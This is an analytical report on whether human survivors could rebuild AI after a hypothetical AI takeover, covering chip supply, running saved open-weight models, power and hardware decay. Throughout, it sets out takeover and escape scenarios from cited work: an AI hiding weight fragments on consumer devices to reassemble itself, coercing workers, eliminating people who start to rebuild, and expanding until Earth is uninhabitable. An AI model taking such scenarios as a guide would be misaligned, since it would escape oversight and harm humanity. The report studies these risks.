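# Whether surviving humans could rebuild AI capability after an AI takeover

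## What rebuilding AI would mean and what AI is made from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not most humans die. Most writing on the subject is about how likely a takeover is and how to prevent it, rather than whether survivors could ever build or run AI of their own again. The answer to this last question bears on whether a takeover would be permanent, which is a large part of what separates an enormous disaster from an existential catastrophe, meaning the lasting destruction of humanity's long-term potential. No one has direct evidence, only calculations about computers, the history of industries that people have lost or restarted, and published arguments.

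Here, the *entrenched AI* is the AI system, or group of systems, that holds control after a takeover. A *counter-AI* is an AI that survivors build or run for their own purposes, independent of the entrenched one.

### When a loss of control is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. In the last, people survive and may even live comfortably, but they have no meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet this definition, nor does a temporary loss of human control or a long delay in recovering it. Anyone who calls a society's loss permanent because it has not recovered by some date must still explain why it could not realistically recover later.

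A counter-AI is one such route, which is why it matters whether survivors could rebuild AI. If they could build a counter-AI and regain influence with its help, the takeover was not permanent on this definition. Survivors who never rebuilt AI might still recover, for instance because the entrenched AI broke down, so a failure to rebuild would not prove that the takeover was permanent.

Sienicki and Sienicki also write the point as a piece of probability accounting:

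chance of a permanent endpoint by way of a catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × (1 − Q)

Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened, and it depends partly on the prospects for rebuilding. With invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and Q is 20%, the chance of a catastrophe that leads to one of the endpoints is 8%. If Q is 50%, that chance falls to 5%. The identity alone does not produce an estimate, and it leaves out gradual loss of control without a catastrophe, for which Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term. They also warn against multiplying separate chances for survival, the capacity to run a civilisation and human influence, since these can share causes. The warning matters here because survivors could have one without another. They might have working factories but live under an AI's rule, or be free but live among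 ruins.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Impossible cases vary in severity and need not involve extinction, but they last indefinitely, and Gruetzemacher assigns them no plan for response or recovery. The useful work on them comes beforehand, through measures such as giving power plants a physical shutdown that only humans can operate, which would move a case from impossible to extremely costly. Gruetzemacher therefore treats permanence as a property of the scenario, while Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as a claim that needs its own evidence. Their approach suits the present question better, because whether control can be regained may depend on what the survivors can build, and classifying the case first would assume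 the answer.

Not every definition includes permanence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety laboratory Apollo Research, surveyed definitions of loss of control and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas several expert statements describe having no clear path back. Stix and colleagues reserve the label "strict" for losses that are both permanent and maximally severe, such as extinction, and they set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain to classify. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control much more broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, which might last only a few hours. "Permanent" below has the meaning Sienicki and Sienicki give it.

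### The inputs to AI

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading AI system requires extensive data, specialised labour and large-scale computing power, and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For survivors, a more detailed list is more useful: model weights, chips, electricity, data, software and methods, and skilled people.

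A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units, and they hold what the model has learned. They are stored as an ordinary file, from a few gigabytes to a terabyte or more, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some companies keep their weights private, while others release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and keep. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the fact that no one can recall these models after release as a hazard, but it would help survivors of a takeover.

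The calculations run on specialised *chips*, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do a great many multiplications at once. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H800, which Chinese laboratories have used, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. According to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips from the latest twelve months make up roughly three fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). Any hardware survivors inherited would therefore be mostly recent, but it would wear out.

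*Electricity* is perhaps the most complex item, though it sounds the simplest. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that the grid depends on people to run power plants and on others to manufacture replacements for the many parts that break. A single computer can get by on much less, but powering a datacentre takes a good part of an industrial economy.

*Data* are the text, images and other examples that a model learns from. Developers gather them from across the internet, then filter and clean them, which takes a lot of labour. *Software and methods* are the programs that run or train a model, and the knowledge of which design choices work. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that outsiders know little about how companies make their most advanced models. Some of this knowledge therefore exists only inside a few firms.

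It is also expensive to acquire. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Someone who already knew what worked could in theory skip much of that. The three companies are only weak evidence for this, because MiniMax and Z.ai both trail the leaders, but only MiniMax spent a much larger share on final runs than OpenAI.

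*Skilled people* are the last item on the list, and a major one. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Some of what those staff know is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people and teams have but that documents do not capture.

An entrenched AI would need most of the same things. Gruetzemacher lists datacentres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots as what an advanced AI needs to operate at global scale, with the robots doing the work people do now. A *self-sufficient AI* has enough robots, power and factories to maintain and copy itself with no humans alive. AI Impacts judged that existing systems are nowhere close to that, and concluded that an AI which killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. If that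 is right, an AI that took over before it was self-sufficient would have a reason to keep skilled people and working industry around. Otherwise it would stop running, and any survivors would be left without it.

### Training a model and running it

Training produces the weights. In pre-training, the longest stage, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights as it makes mistakes. For leading models, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and more human labour. Running a model, called inference, uses the weights to answer a question or carry out a task without changing them.

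Training a model takes far more computation than running it. A standard rule of thumb is that producing one token, which is a word or piece of a word, takes about 2 FLOP for each weight in use, while training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of training data. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while using it to write a page of 700 tokens takes about 10¹⁴. The training run takes as much arithmetic as writing some 60 billion pages. Newer "reasoning" models narrow the gap somewhat because they write long intermediate steps before they answer, but it is still vast. Survivors could therefore be able to run a model but have no hope of training one as capable.

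People who have a working model can adjust it by training it further on a small set of examples, or use its answers to train a new model, which is called distillation. Both methods take far fewer resources than starting from nothing, but they require that someone saved a capable model.

### How chips come into being

A *fab* is a factory that makes computer chips. Its machines build circuits on thin discs of silicon by repeating a few operations hundreds of times: they lay down a film, print a pattern on it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and alter the silicon underneath.

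A *process node* is a generation of chipmaking technology. The industry names each node by a length, such as 90 nm or 5 nm (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The length once matched a real feature of the transistor but is now closer to a brand name. A smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, and a denser chip generally does more arithmetic for the same electricity.

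*Lithography* is the printing step. A machine projects light from a patterned plate onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, work at wavelengths down to 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work at 13.5 nm and print the finest layers of the newest chips.

### Four levels of rebuilding, four starting conditions

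"Rebuilding AI" could mean anything from switching on a surviving computer to recreating the world's most advanced factories. The levels below are this report's own way of dividing that range.

| Level | What survivors manage to do | What it chiefly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run a saved model | A copy of the weights, software, a few working chips, some power |
| 2 | Train a new model on surviving chips | Many chips in one network, steady power, data, people who know the methods |
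| 3 | Make new chips of an older generation | A fab, its tools and materials, experienced staff |
| 4 | Make leading-edge AI chips in quantity | EUV lithography and the wide network of suppliers behind it |

The levels get harder from top to bottom, but a society need not reach them in order. People made chips long before anyone trained a large model, so a society could reach level 3 without passing through level 2. Levels 1 and 2 depend on surviving chips, and once those have failed, only a society at level 3 or 4 still has AI. A society could also succeed without reaching level 4. Sienicki and Sienicki do not require a recovering civilisation to reproduce present technology, and a modest counter-AI in the right place might do more for human influence than a fab would.

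The starting conditions, which are also this report's own, describe what survivors would have around them. In condition A, industry is intact and the AI runs it. Every input exists in working order, and the obstacle is getting access. In condition B, the world is partly in ruins and the AI is still running, so survivors have to salvage what they need within reach of an AI that might try to stop them.

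In condition C, the world is partly in ruins and the AI is gone. The AI might have failed for lack of maintenance, or people might have stopped it in a way that did terrible harm. The most drastic measure Gruetzemacher considers is an emergency shutdown of power and production, which would probably disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. But Gruetzemacher also describes how an AI could hide pieces of its weights on consumer devices and reassemble itself when conditions eased, so survivors who restored their networks might find themselves back in condition B. In condition D, scattered survivors have no industry at all, and growing food may matter more to them than whether an AI still runs somewhere.

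Four levels and four conditions make sixteen questions, and their answers differ widely. In condition C, reaching level 1 might take one undamaged computer, the right file, a generator and a person who knows how to use them. In condition D, reaching level 4 would require rebuilding most of an industrial economy. In condition A, the leading-edge fabs are already running, and the difficulty at every level is that they belong to the other side. People who answer "could they rebuild?" with a simple yes or no are usually assuming one of these cases without saying so.

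Rebuilding AI at any level would not by itself restore human control. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways humans might lose power to AI: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, where humans no longer influence the course of civilisation. A saved model that gives sound advice on crops and medicine would ease incapacitation but might not change the other two. Bales also observes that free humans might build a competing system, which gives an AI in power a motive to deny them freedom. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates control over AI systems from control over the things people care about, and describes how humanity might keep the second without the first. Survivors could also have full control of a counter-AI but very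 little control over anything else.

Survivors might not be able to control the counter-AI either. The *International AI Safety Report* judges that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, remains unsolved. Survivors of a takeover by a misaligned AI would be working with the same technology, probably with fewer experts and less testing equipment, so their own model could also be misaligned.

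## Judging what a takeover would leave

The survivors' starting condition would depend mostly on how much the AI still needed people when it took control. Until it was self-sufficient, it would have reason to preserve the chips, power stations and factories that survivors would also want. The first thing to estimate is therefore whether a takeover would come before or after AI became self-sufficient, and informed people disagree by decades about when AI will reach self-sufficiency.

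### When AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) counts AIs as self-sufficient only if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely without people. Just to stay switched on, they would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, their buildings and the machines inside. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips, build new power sources, and find substitutes for whatever ran short.

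The definition depends on what AIs do in the economy as well as on what they could do. Suppose an AI could run a power station, but people still run them all and there are few robots. If everyone died, the AI might not build enough robots before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it might find a clever way around this. She doubts such a gap between what AIs can do and what they do would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers will hurry to automate their own work. In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years, and more likely than not would arrive within ten.

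In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), published in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep going without humans. Cotra works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

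Lee and Cotra differ much less about AI's intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee would not be surprised if AIs had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts they would have the bodies. Robots can already dance, which is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and no robot hand has the touch sensors or fine control of a human one. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their "brains" are poor, as was true of self-driving cars. She expects broad training on physical tasks to produce general-purpose robots, much as broad training on text produced models that could code, converse and write essays. She also thinks that AIs much smarter than people might skip robots and design tiny self-copying machines that borrow from biology. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it could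 take decades.

Lee's second worry is repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company he visited has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no breakthrough. He also points out that a simple machine that does 90% of a job, with a person to do the rest, is usually cheaper than a humanoid. These points are good evidence about companies that have to make a profit, but weaker evidence about an entrenched AI, which might accept expensive robots to end its dependence on people. It would still need something to repair them.

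Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. For comparison, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, though Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision gears for the joints, which would cap production at about 500,000 robots a year if it did not grow. If robots suddenly became useful and demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

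Suppose factories made 10 million robots in 2031 and output then doubled every year, roughly the pace that Denain and Rivière infer for established kinds of robot after a jump in demand. The running total would pass 100 million in 2034 and a billion in 2037, seven and ten years after the jump. That is slightly faster than Lee's range, even without counting robots that help build other robots, but it also ignores breakdowns. Making 10 million robots a year can sustain a fleet of 100 million if each lasts ten years, but only 10 million if each lasts one. Lee's argument about scale depends heavily on his argument about repair, and no one yet knows how long a humanoid in heavy use would last.

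### How many people an AI would need

Long before an AI became fully self-sufficient, it might get by with far fewer people than it needs now. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far that number could fall before it reached zero. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the physical work while only thousands of people did the rest, as in a nearly automated factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee thinks the remaining work is too spread out for that. If the AI needs ore from a certain mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and someone else has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect the cable. Even if a robot did 99% of each job, a person would have to be there to do the rest. Lee does not know whether the total would be millions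 or hundreds of millions, but he is confident it would be more than thousands.

For survivors, the number of human workers an AI still needs may matter more than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers in many countries would have to keep a good part of society going to provide them with food, medicine and housing, and many of those workers could stop work or sabotage it. An AI that needed only a few thousand could guard them in a handful of places and let everyone else die. Cotra makes the related point that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

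It also matters what kind of workers an AI keeps. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Such an AI would need people's manual labor but not their expertise. Lee doubts that AIs would pick up all the unwritten knowledge in industry, and suspects that chip factories might stand idle for decades if their staff vanished. Cotra replies that AIs will have trained on much of this knowledge, because automating skilled work is profitable, and could learn the rest by trial and error. If she is right, an AI might keep few experts at work, and survivors could lose the skills they would need to rebuild AI even while industry kept running.

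To judge what a takeover at some future date would leave, one could start with what Cotra and Lee say they would watch. Both would look at how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee also stresses the robots' cost and how easily people can repair them, while Cotra stresses how good their hands are. Cotra also wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count how many people could die without the AIs noticing. Lee would give less weight to automation by specialised machines, because he expects them to keep needing a human for the last 1%.

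### What follows for the starting conditions

The table sets out the main possibilities. It is an inference from the AI's needs and carries no probabilities.

| When the AI takes control | What happens next | What survivors face |
|---|---|---|
| Before it is self-sufficient | It keeps people at work and industry running | A |
| Before it is self-sufficient | The economy fails and the AI fails with it | C |
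| Before it is self-sufficient | The economy fails, but the AI keeps some sites going | B |
| After | It keeps industry and tolerates people | A |
| After | Fighting ruins part of the world | B |
| After | People live on outside the AI's economy, with no industry of their own | D |
| After | Its expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable | No survivors |

An AI that struck early would aim for condition A, but it might miscalculate. For example, a pandemic it released to weaken governments could also kill the people who ran its power stations. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people give about AI risk, includes one speaker who expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to arrive before AI can sustain itself. On this view, a collapse of civilisation would end the AI but spare some humans. The result would be condition C, or condition D if the collapse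 were severe enough.

The argument works only if the AI has no way to survive the collapse. Cotra's definition requires indefinite growth, but an AI would need much less than that to last a few years. Solar panels keep producing power for decades without a grid, and a world with far fewer people would have plenty of spare chips. An AI with a few sites and some passable robots might salvage enough to keep running, and survivors would then be in condition B, competing with it for the same leftovers. An early strike is therefore hard to distinguish from a late one, because an AI that can't run the world's industry could still survive its collapse.

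*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a more formal reason to think that dependence protects people. In its mathematical model, AI systems multiply, compete and sometimes fail together, and humans help to restore them. If AIs cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population leaves them with less help after each failure. AI numbers then fall, as does the harm they do, and the human population never reaches zero. This protection is lost when AIs can grow without human help. The model relies on natural selection among AI systems, so none of them needs to understand the danger of losing people. It is weak evidence about a sudden attack, and a population above zero could still be very small.

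Condition A would be less secure than it looks, because an AI that depended on people would have good reason to end that dependence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines two AI systems that win a war with the help of human allies, then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while building a fleet of robots that can run an economy without people. When the fleet is ready, the AIs harvest living things, including humans, for materials and fuel. Survivors would have their best chance to act before then, while they still had working industry and some bargaining power. That period could last decades on Lee's forecast, or a few years on Cotra's. Both forecasts were made for a world run by people, however, and an AI that could direct whole industries might have the robots ready sooner.

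Humans would lose bargaining power along the way. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this and finds that the AI's gains from trade with humans fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. Institutions such as property rights protect people only while that dependence, together with what the AI would lose in a conflict, outweighs the share of resources that humans need. According to the paper, an AI that no longer needed people would not necessarily leave them alone, because it would still want land, energy and materials, and could outbid people for them.

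### Whether anyone would survive

People who doubt that AI could cause extinction often point out how hard it is to kill everyone. Forecasters made this argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which they and subject experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Far more people than that live in remote and harsh places, and the forecasters argued that an AI would have little reason to seek out people who posed no threat to it.

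The forecasters' estimates also reflect doubt that AI will become dangerous at all, so they are not estimates of who would survive a takeover. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, but both figures take into account the chance that no takeover happens.

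In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes how a team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that AI could not wipe humans out. They concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

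Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be very hard but possible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to want extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support as society collapsed. The last requirement is close to self-sufficiency, so the analysis supports the view that an AI that attacked too early would leave survivors. But an AI needs secrecy only while people can still stop it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. This assumes that survivors could not rebuild enough to threaten the AI.

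*Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page on AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, argues that AI could cause human extinction without deliberately trying to. A superintelligence in uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially, cover the Earth with datacentres and power plants, and heat it beyond what humans can bear. It might even take the planet apart for materials. Living far from any city, which helps against a bomb or a disease, would not protect people from this. The argument assumes that the AI wins completely, wants to expand without limit and cares nothing for people. The site acknowledges that people might survive if someone stopped the AI partway, or if it cared about them even slightly.

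The main dispute is over how much a slight concern would achieve. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees that expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to prevent it, but argues that keeping people alive would probably mean delaying the expansion by less than a month and giving up less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because training left it with some concern for them or because others who cared, possibly aliens, would trade for their survival. A small motive might still fail, for instance if rival AIs were racing each other to expand, so Greenblatt puts the chance that the motive exists and is enough at about 70%.

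Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction, mostly through industrial expansion. These are rough personal estimates, described in the notes as low-effort, and they depend heavily on that 85%. One reader who accepted the argument's structure put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction the most likely result.

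Even if Greenblatt's numbers are right and there is a 75% chance that someone survives, the chance that anyone could rebuild is lower. An AI with only a very small motive to spare people might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere outside. They would be in an extreme form of condition A, with a vast industry around them and no access to any of it. The people in remote places whom the forecasters had in mind would be freer, but AISafety.info says an AI might ignore them only as long as they did not start to rebuild civilisation.

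## Running preserved models on surviving chips

Level 1 is the fastest way for survivors to have AI again, because the expensive work of training the models is already done and many homes have everything needed to run them. What survivors would gain depends on how good the saved models are and how long the hardware keeps working.

### How good the saved models are

In early December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical tasks at a computer's command line, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%.

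An open-weight model's lag can be measured as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that combines many tests and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different index and found an average lag of four months.

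Other tests show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The furniture test is closer to the repair work survivors would want help with. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

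Open models trail closed ones by three to ten months, which hardly matters to survivors who want a teacher or an engineer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can do tasks that would take a skilled person 8 to 12 hours, and that open models reach the same level about 4.4 months later. A model that can do most of a day's skilled work on a computer would be a great help to people who had lost their experts. It would be much less help against an entrenched AI, which would presumably be far more capable than anything the public could download. These figures apply to a takeover in late 2026. A later one would leave better models behind, provided companies were still releasing them.

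Survivors would be more likely to find a small model than the best one. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reported in summer 2026 that models with under a billion weights accounted for 83% of downloads where the size was known, and models with over 100 billion for only 1%. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads ever. Downloads are a poor measure of how many copies survive, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and people delete what they don't use. Still, small models are probably on disks all over the world, while the largest are mostly in datacentres.

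### Fitting a model into memory

A chip runs a model quickly only if the weights fit in its memory. The sum is short:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually release weights at 16 or 8 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits, a form of *quantisation*, makes the file much smaller but usually reduces accuracy slightly.

| Model size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
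|---|---|---|---|
| 27.8 billion weights | 56 GB | 14 GB | One 24 GB gaming card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two 24 GB cards |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

The last row is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose size comes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. The first row is Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. A 4-bit version on Hugging Face, *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4*, takes up 19.5 GB rather than the calculated 14 GB, because its maker left the most sensitive parts at full precision. The chip also needs memory for the conversation. Popular AI (2026), in *How much VRAM do you need for a local LLM?*, warns that a card that can handle a short chat can run out of memory on a long document, and suggests 64 GB or more for comfortable use of a 70-billion-weight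 model.

Epoch AI found in August 2025, however, that one top gaming card could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the practical lag might be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks. A year later, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* called Qwen3.8-27B easily the most capable model for a consumer machine. It scored 52 on an index where Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model, scored 60. It runs on an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with 24 GB of memory.

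Larger models can fit too, if someone designs them for it. Bartlett (2026), in *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, ran a 74-billion-weight model from Nvidia on that same card at about 90 tokens a second. However, compressing a model further can make it less accurate. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (2026), Bartlett tried a version of Qwen3.8-27B compressed to 7.2 GB, or about 2 bits per weight. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version but got only 12 of 47 items right on a sorting test, compared with the 4-bit version's 19.

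Survivors who were short of fast memory could also accept slower output in order to run a larger model. The computer has to read every weight in use to produce each token, so the most tokens it can produce per second is the amount of memory it can read per second divided by the size of those weights. An RTX 3090 reads about 936 GB a second, so it could produce at most 48 tokens a second from the 19.5 GB file, or a 700-token page in about 15 seconds at best.

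The largest models use only a small fraction of their weights at a time. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights, which take up 1.2 TB at 4 bits each, but it uses only 95 billion of them, or about 48 GB, for each token. A desktop computer that read these from a fast solid-state drive at 7 GB a second would need about seven seconds per token, or 80 minutes per page. That is too slow for conversation but might be acceptable for a hard question about a water pump.

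Running a preserved model takes software as well as weights and chips, and the software is the easiest to forget. The standard instructions for running Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, begin with installing a program over the internet. Anyone preparing for a takeover would have to save that program, the operating system and the graphics card driver along with the weights.

### How many chips there are and who has them

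In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The H100 is Nvidia's main datacentre chip of 2022, with 80 GB of memory. If the stock grew about 2.5 times over the following year, in line with chip sales, it would be near 40 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. If only one in ten thousand chips survived in working order and within reach, people would still have the equivalent of 4,000 H100s, or 500 eight-chip servers, each able to answer many people at once.

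A worldwide shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to make Level 1 fail. Access is a more serious problem, because the chips are so concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power it surveyed was in the United States and 15% in China, and that companies owned 80% of it. The survey covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. Survivors in most countries would have no large AI datacentre nearby, and in conditions A and B the entrenched AI would hold or watch the ones that existed.

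Even an abandoned datacentre would take work to use. Many of the newest chips come in liquid-cooled racks of 72, with each rack drawing about 120 kW, and survivors couldn't remove one chip and plug it into a desktop computer. Operators also encrypt disks and lock the software that starts each machine. Survivors might be able to wipe a server and load their own system, but they would lose any weights stored on it.

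Gaming cards have none of these problems. Manufacturers ship tens of millions a year in total, to almost every country, and the cards fit ordinary computers. No one could round them all up quickly. Most have less than 24 GB of memory, so they would run weaker models. In condition B, a few thousand scattered cards might be more useful to survivors than a datacentre that the AI could find from its heat and power lines.

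### Power without a grid

A desktop computer with one large graphics card draws about 0.5 kW. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 12 kW with cooling, and a small cluster of 16 such servers needs about 190 kW. The table shows what each would need to run day and night. Its figures are based on 4 kWh a day from each kilowatt of solar panels, 3.3 kWh from a litre of diesel, and a water turbine that captures 60% of the energy in a 10-metre drop.

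| | Energy per day | Solar panels | Diesel per day | Water flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | 12 kWh | 3 kW | 4 litres | 9 litres a second |
| One server | 290 kWh | 72 kW | 90 litres | 200 litres a second |
| Small cluster | 4,600 kWh | 1,150 kW | 1,400 litres | 3,300 litres a second |

A single computer needs only a modest set of rooftop solar panels and a battery, or a small stream to drive a turbine. The server would need enough solar panels to cover the roof of a large barn, and the cluster would need a small solar farm or an existing hydroelectric station. A 10,000-litre tank of diesel would run the cluster for a week or the server for about four months. In theory it would run the single computer for seven years, but untreated diesel keeps for only about a year, so it would be useful mainly for getting started.

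Solar panels lose around half a percent of their output a year, but the electronics that convert their current often fail after 10 to 15 years, and batteries wear out too. In a northern winter, the panels might produce a quarter of the figure assumed here. Survivors could tolerate that, because a model that only answers questions can stop at sunset and restart in the morning. A hydroelectric station is the best source for anything larger, since it runs at night and people can maintain much of it with ordinary metalworking.

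Running a whole datacentre would probably require at least part of the grid. Restarting a dead grid is called a *black start*. Most large power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so engineers begin with stations that can start without outside power, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a battery or a diesel engine. They send power down a line to a bigger station, start it, and then connect customers in small blocks. Supply has to match demand at each step, or the generators trip and the process starts again. Once several areas are running separately, engineers synchronise and join them.

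Spain and Portugal did this after the blackout of 28 April 2025, and had power back almost everywhere by the next morning. They had undamaged equipment, trained crews, working telephones and live connections to France and Morocco. Survivors might have none of those, and each week without power would make the job harder as batteries at substations ran flat.

Damage to large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations and long-distance lines, would be worse. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, most are built to order, and the steel in their cores comes from a few mills. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer in 2025 at 128 weeks, about two and a half years, even with the whole world economy running. Survivors might move a transformer from a site that was no longer running if they found one that matched and had a way to carry it. It would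 be easier to give up on the national grid and put the computers next to a power station, where smaller, more common transformers would be enough.

### How long the hardware would last

If a fixed fraction *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody makes more, the number left after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀(1 − f)^t

where N₀ is the number at the start. A loss of 9% a year leaves half the chips after about 7.3 years.

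| Failures per year | Left after 5 years | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 6% |
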